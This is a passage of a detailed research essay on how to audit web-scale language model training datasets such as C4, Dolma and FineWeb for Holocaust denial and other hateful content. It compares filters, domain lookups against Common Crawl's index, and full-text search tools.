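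Some of the rules about a page's shape come from DeepMind's MassiveText dataset, and the datasheet for Dolma, which uses the same set, spells them out. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, for instance, and at least 80% of its words must contain a letter. FineWeb's builders added three rules of their own. They drop a page if:

- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines
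- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters

In a test on one snapshot, these three together removed about 22% of the tokens.

All three invented pages pass, and the rant does so because it has proper paragraphs. If the same slurs came from a chat log with a few words per line, the page would fail the rule on short lines. FineWeb may therefore hold less extremist chat than extremist prose, even though the rule doesn't check for hateful content. Penedo and colleagues say in their datasheet that a "significant number" of documents with toxic or harmful content remain, but they give no figure.

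### FineWeb-Edu's idea of educational

To select pages for FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, Meta's language model, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model on 410,000 of those scores, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens, and kept every page it scored 3 or higher.

Llama 3 follows a prompt to score each page by adding up points. A page earns its third point if it is "appropriate for educational use", introduces ideas relevant to school curricula and is coherent, even if some of its ideas are too hard for young pupils. The prompt has no criterion for whether the page is true or cites reliable sources.

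The rant will almost certainly fail. The camp history should do well, since the finished dataset has a larger share of pages on "History, Culture, Politics" than FineWeb does. The denial essay is harder to predict. It is coherent, covers a subject taught in schools and reads like a textbook, so it could reach 3 under the prompt's wording. But the prompt leaves room for judgment, and Llama 3, which has had safety training, may well rate Holocaust denial as inappropriate for a classroom. The smaller classifier trained on Llama 3's scores may not have learned that distinction, because its training sample could have contained only a few denial pages.

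The classifier's published accuracy doesn't show whether it filters out denial essays. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 82% at the threshold of 3, but the test treated Llama 3's own scores as the truth. If Llama 3 gave a denial essay a 3, the test would count the classifier as correct for also scoring it 3 or higher.

FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 8.7%. Text that the classifier keeps at a higher rate than this becomes more common in the result. For example, if it kept 20% of denial text, denial would be 2.3 times as prevalent in FineWeb-Edu as in FineWeb, even though the classifier had removed four-fifths of it. If it kept 2%, prevalence would fall by more than three-quarters. Nobody seems to have measured the actual rate, though doing so would take little effort.

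A looser version of FineWeb-Edu, with a threshold of 2, contains 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb*. FineWeb-Edu is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on the language model of that name, lists FineWeb-Edu text from snapshots up to 2025 among the model's training data.

In the table below, the middle three columns are deductions from the rules. The last column gives the closest thing that researchers have measured.

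| Filter | Rant | Denial essay | Camp history | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Removed | Kept | Removed | Removed 7.6% of documents, many of them not sexual |
| Dolma's classifiers | Loses its worst sentences | Kept | Kept, perhaps without some quotations | Removed 1.01% or 5.5–7.3% of text |
| FineWeb's address list and quality rules | Kept | Kept | Kept | Three of the rules removed about 22% of tokens in a test |
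| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Removed | Uncertain | Probably kept | F1 of 82% against Llama 3's scores |

Of the three pages, only the essay remains in C4, which is the worst outcome for anyone worried about denial. An audit of C4 that counts slurs would mostly measure how well the word list worked.

### What filtering costs the people it is meant to protect

Two recent studies ran several filters over the same text, so the filters can be compared directly. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They found the people named in each sample, about 128,000 mentions on average, and looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people built mainly from Wikidata. Then they applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. The table gives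 the results for four of the filters. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and the Wikipedia filter removes documents that don't resemble Wikipedia articles.

| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

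Under every word list and toxicity classifier, a group of women lost the most. The filters were partly working as intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The figures for C4's list understate its effect because the study removed single sentences, while C4's builders removed the whole page, including everyone else named on it.

The filters flag different content as harmful. C4's list mostly caught sexual words, and its five most frequent matches included "nude" and "dick". The latter probably matched some people's names, since the sample consisted of sentences about named people. The most frequent Hatebase match was "slave", a word that almost any history of Nazi forced labour would use. Profanity-check, another popular tool, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

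Quality filters were not a substitute for safety filters. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences became about 6% more common in the remaining text. The paper's text gives a slightly different figure for this filter, which would make the increase larger. A similar filter, based on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of all sentences and 30.7% of the flagged ones, which made flagged sentences 26% more common. C4, Dolma and FineWeb don't use these two filters, but GPT-3's developers used one of the same kind. The flags came from word lists and classifiers, which are often wrong.

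*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters, including C4's list and Dolma's classifier, and three guardrails, which are programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. The test sentences came from the same Common Crawl snapshot and mentioned a gender or a region of the world. C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. Dolma's classifier showed a much smaller gap and flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones (20.5% against 23.0%).

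These percentages look much higher than the 1.6–4.2% in the earlier study because the base is different. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 76.8% therefore means that C4's list flagged about three-quarters of the sentences about transgender people in that subset, not three-quarters of all such sentences on the web. A group could have a high rate in this table and still lose few sentences overall, so the paper's claim that filters flag marginalised groups too often needs a count over all the sentences.

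Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so this figure can't serve as a general error rate. The students' agreement was also modest, with a kappa of 0.46. They cited first-person testimony as a reason for keeping 16 sentences. Filters could likewise flag a Holocaust survivor's account of abuse that is worth keeping.

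The filters also appear to have missed some harmful text. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, one guardrail program put 2,948 (1.1%) in its category for toxicity and harmful representation of groups. Nobody checked all 2,948 by hand, so some may be misclassified.

Neither study covers religion, which Stranisci and colleagues name as a subject for future work. C4's list probably removes a good deal of writing by and about Jews, since so much of it deals with Nazi persecution, but neither study measures how much.

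### The case for filtering anyway

Dataset builders have good reasons to filter. They want models less likely to produce abuse, and Soldaini and colleagues found that removing toxic sentences also improved benchmark results. Some crude automatic rule is unavoidable at this scale, and leaving everything in would also harm people. The damage from filtering can be small. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Dolma's classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. Even C4's list was more accurate than its reputation suggests. In the hand-checked sample, 64% of the removed documents mentioning "gay" and 78% of those mentioning "lesbian" were offensive or sexual.

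Dodge and colleagues nonetheless recommend against blocklists, because a word's meaning depends on who uses it and people can express hatred without using any listed word. Their reasons do not rule out classifiers that evaluate a sentence or page in context.

Losing some legitimate text to remove slurs seems defensible if the filter works on sentences, as Dolma's does. The same loss looks much harder to defend for denial, because none of these filters was designed to recognise a false claim about history. C4's word list can remove histories of the camps from a dataset and still leave in a politely worded essay that denies what happened there. A filter for denial would have to judge what a page argues, and its builders would need to settle questions of definition that Google's engineers could avoid by using a word list.

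Developers are disclosing less about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones seldom contain enough detail to reproduce the filtering. They list ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, whose reports mention no filter for harmful content. GPT-4 may not belong on that list, since Soldaini and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that it used word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies.

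With open datasets, an auditor can compare the text before and after filtering. Dodge and colleagues published the version of C4 made without the word list, so an auditor can run the same search on both versions to see what the list removed. The comparison takes more work with Dolma, where an auditor can use the address kept with each web document to find the original page in Common Crawl and see which sentences are missing.

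## Looking up known websites

C4, Dolma and FineWeb keep each page's web address, so looking up a list of known websites takes minutes and costs very little, but knowing which websites to look for is hard.

### Making the list

Auditors usually borrow a list of websites made for another purpose. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a paper about abusive output from language models, matched existing ratings of news sites' factual reliability to the domains in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Documents from the unreliable sites were toxic much more often.

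For Holocaust denial, an auditor could start with *Holocaust Denial*, a profile of denial groups by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that monitors extremism. The auditor would still need to work out which domains to list. For example, one group has a publishing arm and has launched a free online encyclopedia, and a list with only the group's main site will miss these if they have their own domains. An American list will probably also include few sites in other languages.

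*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger list to count state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over news outlets. It lists television channels, radio stations and newspapers, so they had a language model suggest a web address for each one. They checked every suggestion by hand and searched for the right address where the model had failed. The final list has 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries.

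### Matching the addresses

One website can use several addresses, and one domain can host many unrelated websites. Suppose the list contains example.org.

| Address in the dataset | Does it belong to the listed site? | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| www.example.org, m.example.org, de.example.org | Yes (main, mobile and German versions) | Match on the registered domain |
| notexample.org | No | Match whole names, not any address that ends in the same letters |
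| The domain the site used before it moved | Yes, for those years | Add it to the list with dates |
| One blog on a shared service such as Blogger | Only if the list names that blog | Match on the full host name |
| One person's pages on a university site | Only if the list names those pages | Match on the start of the path |

Changed domains are easy to overlook. Li and colleagues listed only current addresses, and they warn that this may undercount outlets in older crawls. The problem is probably worse for extremist sites, because hosting companies and domain registrars sometimes drop them. A list can also overcount, because somebody else can register an abandoned domain and put up something harmless, so each entry needs a start and an end date.

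### Querying the index

Common Crawl's *URL Index* is a table with one row for each page captured in a snapshot. Each row gives the page's address, registered domain, host name, capture time, language and location in the archive, but not its text. Common Crawl has published the table since 2018 and called it the Columnar Index until recently.

The usual way to search the index is Amazon Athena, a paid service that runs database queries on files in Amazon's cloud. Common Crawl's guide has a sample query that counts the rows for each registered domain among the Maltese addresses in one snapshot. To look up denial sites, an auditor would replace the filter for Maltese addresses with a list of the sites' domains. The query should also search only the "warc" part of the index, which holds the successful fetches (see a reply in *Feature suggestion*, a 2024 thread on Common Crawl's mailing list).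 Other parts record robots.txt files and failed requests.

Athena charges by the amount of data it reads. The index for one snapshot is about 300 GB, so querying it costs at most about $1.50. Searching 100 snapshots would cost at most about $150, and normally much less, because Athena reads only the columns the query uses.

Auditors no longer need Athena for recent crawls. Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* (2026) shows how to query the index of a 2.19-billion-page snapshot directly from the company's storage, in a few minutes and for a few cents. The guide warns that grouping by registered domain lumps all Blogger blogs together. It also warns that capture counts don't measure a site's popularity, because they depend on robots.txt and on how fast the site lets the crawler work.

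*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) already provides domain statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the URL of every document in three derived datasets: C4, the English RefinedWeb and the multilingual CulturaX.

| Resource | What it covers | What an auditor can count |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's URL Index | Monthly snapshots | Captured pages, by domain or host name |
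| Hagar's domain counts | 96 snapshots | Pages per domain |
| Hagar's address lists | C4 (365 million addresses), RefinedWeb (968 million), CulturaX (7.18 billion) | Documents from any site |
| Li and colleagues' dataset | State media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | 118 million articles, with their text |

The April 2024 file in Hagar's collection *CC-domain-counts* has 64.1 million rows, nearly twice the number of registered domains in a recent snapshot. The file presumably lists subdomains separately, so an auditor would have to add up the counts for each site's subdomains.

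With both kinds of count, an auditor can estimate how much of a site the filters removed. If the April 2019 snapshot has 5,000 pages from a site and C4, which Google made from that snapshot, has 1,000, then filtering and deduplication removed four-fifths of the pages. Token counts have to come from the datasets, because the URL Index has no text.

Some datasets lack usable web addresses. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that GPT-2's original training data came without them. The copy of OpenWebText described in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of ten large datasets, has no address field either. *RealToxicityPrompts* did have addresses for OpenWebText, though, so it may be worth looking for another release.

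### The Washington Post's study of C4

The Washington Post published the best-known domain lookup in April 2023. Two of its journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. Google did not offer C4 for download, so they turned to the Allen Institute for AI, which had rebuilt it. The institute sent them the 1,000 domains with the most tokens. The journalists planned to sort these into categories by hand, but then found that they accounted for only 8% of the tokens.

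They asked for the rest and received all 15.7 million domains. (The introduction to Dodge and colleagues' C4 paper gives 365 million domains, but the paper's table shows that this is the number of documents.) Chen and Schaul merged mobile and language versions of the same site, so Wikipedia's many subdomains became one entry, and ranked the sites by number of tokens.

The analytics firm Similarweb had categories for about 10 million of the domains, or two-thirds. The remaining third had no category, often because the site was no longer accessible. Sites that have closed or lost their hosting will therefore be overrepresented in that third, and they likely include some extremist sites. The Post's staff also spent days checking domain names that contained slurs or obscenities. That works for sites with openly hateful names, but the Southern Poverty Law Center notes that deniers try to pass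 as scholars, so their domain names may look respectable.

Gizmodo's summary of the results, *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, lists Google Patents first with 0.46% of the tokens, followed by Wikipedia with 0.19%. The Russian state outlet RT and the right-wing site Breitbart were in the top 200. Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, ranked 27,505th, far above the message board 4chan. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens.

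C4 has about 156 billion tokens by the count Dodge and colleagues use, so 0.00004% is about 62,000 tokens. Because the percentage is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 55,000 to 70,000. At C4's average of about 430 tokens per document, 62,000 tokens is roughly 145 documents, or the length of a short novel. Google Patents supplied about 11,500 times as many tokens.

A rank is even less informative. Stormfront was in the top 0.2% of the domains in C4, although its rank of 27,505th makes it sound obscure. Willison (2023) used the Post's search tool to look up his own site, which ranked 106,649th with 189,767 tokens. Stormfront ranked higher, so it must have had more. If token counts are inversely proportional to rank in this part of the list, Stormfront had about 740,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 210,000 tokens in C4. This estimate relies on a single reference point and could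 easily be off by a third.

None of these figures measures Holocaust denial or antisemitism. Stormfront's members also write about other subjects, and C4's word list left only the forum's more politely worded text.

### State media and atrocities

When governments deny an atrocity, the sites to look up are mostly state media. They are easy to find in a dataset, but the results are much harder to interpret.

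Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow China's censorship rules, including government sites and state media. The list of domains came from a comparison of search censorship in China by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They found pages from 325 of the domains. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024), an earlier version of the study, identifies the missing one as the official site of the government of Macao.

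The result is less striking than it sounds, because a site counts as present if Common Crawl has a single page from it, and the researchers do not report how many pages each site had. Government sites and national newspapers attract plenty of links, so it would have been odd if an archive of more than 250 billion pages had missed many of them. The lookup also covers only the archive, not any dataset made from it.

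Li and colleagues' counts show that a lot of state media survives filtering. FineWeb has 2.35 million English pages from Chinese state outlets and 8.26 million from Russian ones. FineWeb-2 has another 419,000 and 6.22 million, respectively, in other languages. Removing repeats across snapshots would cut the total for all countries from 118 million articles to 58 million.

State media makes up 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot and about 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages there. A model trained on FineWeb-2 would therefore learn a good part of its Uyghur from state media.

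The 17.8% of Uyghur text that comes from state media doesn't necessarily deny China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Li and colleagues label 58.5% of those pages as coming from outlets whose government controls what they publish. The label covers Radio Free Asia and Voice of America, because State Media Monitor reclassified their American parent agency in 2025. Radio Free Asia has reported extensively on the detention camps in Xinjiang. If its Uyghur pages are in the count, some of the "controlled" text documents the persecution.

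The labels also complicate comparisons over time. Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. With the database's 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%, so reclassification explains only part of the increase. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp increase after mid-2024 mainly to independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers, which could raise controlled outlets' share even if they published no more than before.

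Ahmed and colleagues studied what they call sanitised content, meaning text that has been through censorship or self-censorship. That category includes both a provincial government's notice about road repairs and an editorial on Xinjiang. Much censorship also works by omission. A history of Beijing that leaves out the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square keeps its readers ignorant of them but doesn't deny them, so a count of denial should exclude it.

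Comparing outlets can reveal omissions that a page count can't. Li and colleagues sorted statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media into topics. Among the English statements, the Holodomor, the 1932–33 famine in Soviet Ukraine, was one of the topics where a disproportionate share came from Ukrainian outlets. Russian outlets may have ignored the famine, played it down, or covered it accurately but rarely, and someone would have to read the articles to find out which.

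Li and colleagues have released all 118 million articles, so an auditor interested in atrocities could take the analysis further. Searching the Russian part for "Bucha" and carefully reading a random sample of the results would give a first estimate of how often FineWeb's Russian state media pages about the town claim that the killings there were staged. The researchers' case study looked at how the two countries' outlets describe Crimea, a dispute over territory.

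### Denial sites

Nobody appears to have published a lookup of dedicated Holocaust-denial sites in C4, Dolma or FineWeb. The Post's figure for Stormfront is probably the closest match, but Stormfront is a general white supremacist forum.

The gap is surprising, since such a lookup would be one of the easiest audits. Hagar's address list for C4 is free to download, and a few dozen domains are much easier to check by hand than the 1,183 addresses in the state media study. A useful audit would count the documents and tokens from each site, in C4 with and without the word list and in each snapshot of FineWeb. It would also count each site's captures in Common Crawl, to distinguish sites the crawler never reached from sites whose pages the filters removed.

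Finding a known site in a dataset would be more informative than not finding it. If C4 contained 400 documents from a denial site, anyone who trained a model on C4 without further filtering would have included them. If C4 contained none, the site might still be in FineWeb, which draws on far more snapshots.

Publishing the list of sites would let others check the work but would also give readers a directory of denialist material. The auditor could instead publish only the totals and share the list with researchers on request. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it makes errors in the list harder to spot.

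### Pages that a lookup misses or wrongly counts

Even a complete list of denial sites would miss denial on other sites. According to Gizmodo, C4 has text from half a million personal blogs on services such as Medium, Blogspot and WordPress, which is too many to check for a list. Denial also appears in comment sections and forum threads on otherwise harmless sites, and listing a whole site would count its harmless pages too.

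Looking up known websites also misses copies hosted on other domains. Denialist tracts circulate on mirror sites, file-sharing pages and web archives. Threads on 4chan disappear from the site quickly, but other sites archive them, so 4chan's low rank in C4 may be a poor measure of how much of its text the dataset contains.

Matching the text instead of the address can find such copies. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, an online analysis of CulturaX, compared 189.5 million Chinese documents with two collections of official Chinese articles. It split each text into overlapping runs of five words, counted how often each run appeared, and treated two texts as a match if the cosine similarity of their counts was at least 0.2. For example, two articles with 500 distinct runs each would match if they shared at least 100.

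By this test, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched official articles, regardless of which site had published them. A lookup by address could have covered at most 141.1 million of the 189.5 million documents, because two of CulturaX's five sources lack reliable addresses.

An auditor could run the same comparison with well-known denialist pamphlets. This would find full copies on any site but miss most excerpts. For example, a forum page of 2,000 runs that quotes 100 of a pamphlet's 500 runs scores only 0.1. Some matches would be false alarms, such as a historian's page that reprints most of a pamphlet to refute it line by line.

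Lookups can also overcount, because a listed site's total includes any contact forms, book catalogues and articles about other subjects. Reading 100 random documents from each of the largest sites on the list would give a rough idea of how much of the total is denial, and would show whether a domain had changed hands.

Another weakness of counts from the Common Crawl index is that a captured page may contain no article. The crawler does not run JavaScript, so sites that use it to load their text are archived as empty shells, as DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found for a network of pro-China sites. FineWeb's 50-word minimum removes most of these shells. Token counts in the finished dataset are therefore a better measure of the text a model could learn from than capture counts in the archive.

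## Searching the full text for words and phrases

Searching a dataset's full text can find denialist content that a lookup of known denial sites would miss, such as a comment on a gardening forum. The auditor needs an index of the text, because otherwise a program has to read the whole dataset again for every new phrase. Most searches of an index take less than a second.

### How the index works

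Most of the audits that search for words use Elasticsearch, a program that builds an inverted index. This is a list of every word in the dataset, with the documents that contain it and its position in each. Take three invented documents:

1. The camp had two gas chambers.
2. He denied there were gas chambers.
3. The chamber choir sang at the camp.

Part of their index looks like this:

| Word | Documents |
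|---|---|
| camp | 1 (word 2), 3 (word 7) |
| chamber | 3 (word 2) |
| chambers | 1 (word 6), 2 (word 6) |
| gas | 1 (word 5), 2 (word 5) |

Elasticsearch can search for words and phrases without rereading the texts. To find documents with both "gas" and "camp", it compares two short lists and returns document 1. For the phrase "gas chambers", it returns documents 1 and 2, where "chambers" comes directly after "gas".

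Elasticsearch usually simplifies words before indexing them, and simplifies each query in the same way. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a typical set of steps, each of which changes what a search finds. The mildest steps, lowercasing and removing accents, let "Holocaust" match "HOLOCAUST" but also merge some unrelated words.

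Stemming reduces words to a root, so "chamber" and "chambers" become one entry and a search for "chambers" also returns mentions of a chamber choir. The standard English rules group "deny", "denied" and "denying" together but leave "denial" and "denier" separate. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of FineWeb-Edu for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for some transgender people, the top five hits included an investment firm called Transtrend, presumably because stemming had removed the "-ers".

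Stop words are very common words that the index leaves out. Elasticsearch's standard English list includes "no" and "not". In a phrase search, any word can match in the position of a dropped word, so a search for "there were no gas chambers" also finds "there were two gas chambers". An auditor looking for denial therefore needs an index that keeps these words.

A phrase search can allow extra words between the search terms. With a distance of two, "Holocaust hoax" matches "Holocaust was a hoax", but it also matches "Holocaust is no hoax". Fuzzy matching allows differences of one or two letters. It catches misspellings such as "holocost", which some writers may use to avoid moderation, but a fuzzy search for "Jews" also matches "news".

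### Tools that anyone can use

The Allen Institute for AI runs a public search page for C4. It searches the text and web address of each document, and ignores punctuation. It uses Elasticsearch's Standard analyser, which lowercases words but doesn't stem them.

The institute's researchers later built the tools in *What's In My Big Data?*, which combine an Elasticsearch index with programs that scan and count the contents of a whole dataset. They ran 16 analyses on ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes. One looked for toxic language, a much broader category than antisemitism. Depending on the dataset, a classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of the documents, and a word list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%.

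A newer tool, infini-gram, sorts every position in a dataset in dictionary order by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. The sorted list takes a lot of storage. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) used a compressed version that takes 7% of the space, and indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one computer.

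The table shows what each tool covers. The entries for the two infini-gram tools are based on their documentation from mid-2026. DCLM-baseline is another filtered dataset made from Common Crawl, and the Pile is an older mixed collection.

| Tool | Datasets | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| C4 search page | C4 | Documents |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | C4, the Pile, RedPajama, OSCAR and six others | Documents |
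| infini-gram | C4, Dolma 1.7, DCLM-baseline, RedPajama, the Pile, training data of OLMo 2 and OLMoE | Occurrences |
| infini-gram mini | Common Crawl for January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, the Pile | Occurrences |

If a forum thread repeats a slogan 40 times, Elasticsearch counts one document and infini-gram counts 40 occurrences. Auditors who use infini-gram to find the share of documents containing a phrase therefore have to retrieve the matches and remove repeats from the same document.

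According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, users can combine phrases with AND, but by default the tool finds only phrases within 100 tokens of each other. If one of the phrases has more than 50,000 matches, the tool checks a random subset and estimates the total. For two common words, the estimate can even be zero. "Holocaust" surely has more than 50,000 matches in a dataset of trillions of tokens, so an auditor should check whether the tool has marked a count as approximate.

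The table in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists seven monthly crawls, which total about 18.5 billion documents. They are raw Common Crawl data, so a search can find pages that a dataset's filters would have removed. The search is case-sensitive and matches only the exact characters entered. A related tool, described in Infini-News' *API v2*, searches a news collection and can restrict results to certain crawl years, which would help with searches about a recent atrocity such as the killings in Bucha.

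Neither infini-gram nor infini-gram mini lists FineWeb.

### The FineWeb indexing study

Altemir Marinas and colleagues, a Swiss team, have done the most work on searching FineWeb and related datasets. For their 2025 study, they indexed about 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 in four languages: 634 GB of German, 515 GB of French, 329 GB of Italian and 113 MB of Swiss German. The text came from a filtered copy made for a Swiss project to train an open language model, later named Apertus.

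They then searched for every term in the Weaponized Word lexicon, a restricted list of slurs, curses and other abusive expressions in many languages. The German list, which they also used for Swiss German, had 53 terms, the French 75 and the Italian 24. The published averages cover the whole lexicon, so they don't measure antisemitism or denial.

| Type of search | What it looks for | Swiss German | German | French | Italian |
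|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Any word in the term | 210 | 7,755 | 9,163 | 7,360 |
| Phrase | All the words, in order | 21 | 7,590 | 7,607 | 5,887 |
| Exact | One unaltered word | 15 | 5,290 | 4,480 | 5,276 |
| Fuzzy | Similar spellings | 520 | 8,637 | 9,382 | 8,755 |
| Boolean | All the words, or only some, depending on the settings | 210 | 7,755 | 9,163 | 7,360 |

These are average hits per term. Every average for the three large languages is below 10,000, which is suspicious because Elasticsearch, by default, counts hits accurately only up to 10,000 and then reports that there are "at least" that many, according to Elastic's *The _search API*. Elastic's documentation for version 7, which the team used in a later study, gives the same default.

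The Swiss German figures show that the limit was almost certainly in force. The average is 210.02 hits per term for match searches and 21.34 for phrase searches. Multiplying each average by the 53 terms and rounding gives totals of 11,131 and 1,131, which differ by exactly 10,000. One term must have had no hits as a phrase search and reached the limit as a match search.

The most likely candidate is "halt die Fresse", rude German for "shut up", which the paper uses as an example. A match search accepts text containing any one of the three words, including "die", which is German for "the". The boolean average is identical to the match average, so the team evidently ran the boolean search so that it also accepted any of the words.

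The averages for German, French and Italian therefore can't be used as counts. They show little except that most terms had at least 10,000 hits. The Swiss German phrase average of 21 is probably accurate, but the dataset is tiny.

The study describes a single analyser for ordinary searches, with English stop words and English stemming, and mentions no rules for German, French or Italian. The team probably applied English rules to all four languages. English stemming would do little to match different forms of a German verb, such as "leugnen" ("deny") and "leugnet" ("denies"). The English stop-word list would also remove "was" and "will", which mean "what" and "wants" in German. German also joins nouns together, so a search for "Holocaust" will not find "Holocaustleugner" ("Holocaust denier") unless the index splits compounds.

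A follow-up, *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus. More than half of the indexed text came from a less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu, and most of the rest came from FineWeb-2. The follow-up's description of its method doesn't mention stemming or stop words, but its example phrase search still uses stemmed words.

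This time the counts ran into the millions, so the limit no longer applied. The 31 German terms from the Weaponized Word lexicon had 9.9 million hits, an average of about 320,000 each. That is more than 40 times the average for German phrases in the first study. The studies' different term lists and text selections hardly explain such a large gap.

The new totals are complete, but most of the hits are still ordinary language. The lexicon's English terms had 1.25 billion hits, and the most frequent terms were about sex. In other languages, words for "dying" and "killing" were among the most frequent. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues conclude that removing every occurrence of such words would badly damage a model.

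They also searched for the words on the obscenity list that Google used to filter C4. The French entries had 202.5 million hits, more than ten times the German or Italian total. Three of them, "con", "péter" and "bitte", account for 189.6 million. All three are vulgar in French, but "con" is also Spanish and Italian for "with", and "bitte" is German for "please". Without its accent, "péter" matches the name Peter. The index combined several European languages, so most of these hits are probably harmless words in other languages.

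### "Vaccines cause autism"

A search for an exact phrase can return pages with opposite views. In the first study, Altemir Marinas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for phrases associated with misinformation and searched for them in a random selection of their FineWeb-Edu indexes. They published the top results for "vaccines cause autism".

Judging by the excerpts, only one of the five best phrase matches promotes the claim that vaccines cause autism, presenting Japanese data as proof. Another asks whether they do and answers "No". The other three concern American court cases brought by parents who blamed vaccines, and one reports that the judges found no evidence for the claim.

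Five results are too few to estimate a rate, and they aren't a random sample, because Elasticsearch ranks pages by relevance, which favours short pages that repeat the phrase. But these results show why an auditor can't treat the number of hits as the number of pages that endorse a claim. Searches for "Holocaust hoax" will have the same problem.

More specific phrases can help because deniers use jargon that casual writers rarely use, including the titles of pamphlets and the names of supposed experts. Historians who study denial also use this jargon, so some hits will still be rebuttals.

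### The swastikas in C4

Chen and Schaul report in Storybench that they found 72,000 mentions of "swastika" in C4 through the Allen Institute's search tool. This Washington Post count is puzzling because Google's word list should have removed nearly every page with the word.

Neither Storybench nor the public search page specifies whether the tool searches C4 with or without the word-list filter. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe the institute's C4 index as holding 156 billion tokens, the size of the filtered version. But the 72,000 hits suggest the unfiltered version, because they would be about one in every 5,500 of its documents, which seems a believable rate for ordinary web text.

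The explanations that still assume the filtered version are weaker. Plurals are an unlikely explanation because the public page's analyser doesn't stem words, so a search for "swastika" would miss "swastikas" unless the journalists used a wildcard. The tool also searches web addresses, so it must sometimes return a page with the word only in its address, but a page with "swastika" in its address will nearly always have it in the text as well.

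The Post may not have used the same index as the public page. It also reported 200 million hits for the copyright symbol, while the Allen Institute for AI warns that the page can't search for punctuation. The simplest explanation is that the journalists searched a copy of C4 made without the word list.

Anyone could check this in a few minutes. The copy of C4 in infini-gram has 364,868,892 documents, which matches the filtered version. If searching that copy for "swastika" and "Swastika" finds very few matches, the Post almost certainly searched an unfiltered copy. If it finds tens of thousands of matches, the filter let them through, and reading a few should show why.

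Whichever version it describes, the figure of 72,000 doesn't measure antisemitism. The swastika is an old religious symbol in Hinduism and Buddhism, and the word also appears in histories of the Nazi period and in news reports about vandalism.

### Coded terms

Some antisemitic text contains no word that an auditor would think to search for. Writers use coded terms to avoid moderators and to signal that they belong to a group. A well-known example is "globalist", which in some posts means Jews who supposedly control governments and banks. Hyatt hotels also use the word for members of their loyalty scheme.

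Glossaries of coded terms go out of date, so Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues tried to find new terms automatically (*Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*, 2024). They assumed that people who use known codes also invent others and use them in similar contexts.

In one study, researchers began with 16 known expressions, nearly all from a glossary by the American Jewish Committee, and collected 659 posts containing them from lightly moderated platforms. From these posts, they extracted two- and three-word expressions that were frequent and distinctive. After removing the original expressions and any that openly mentioned Jews or Zionists, they had 94 candidates.

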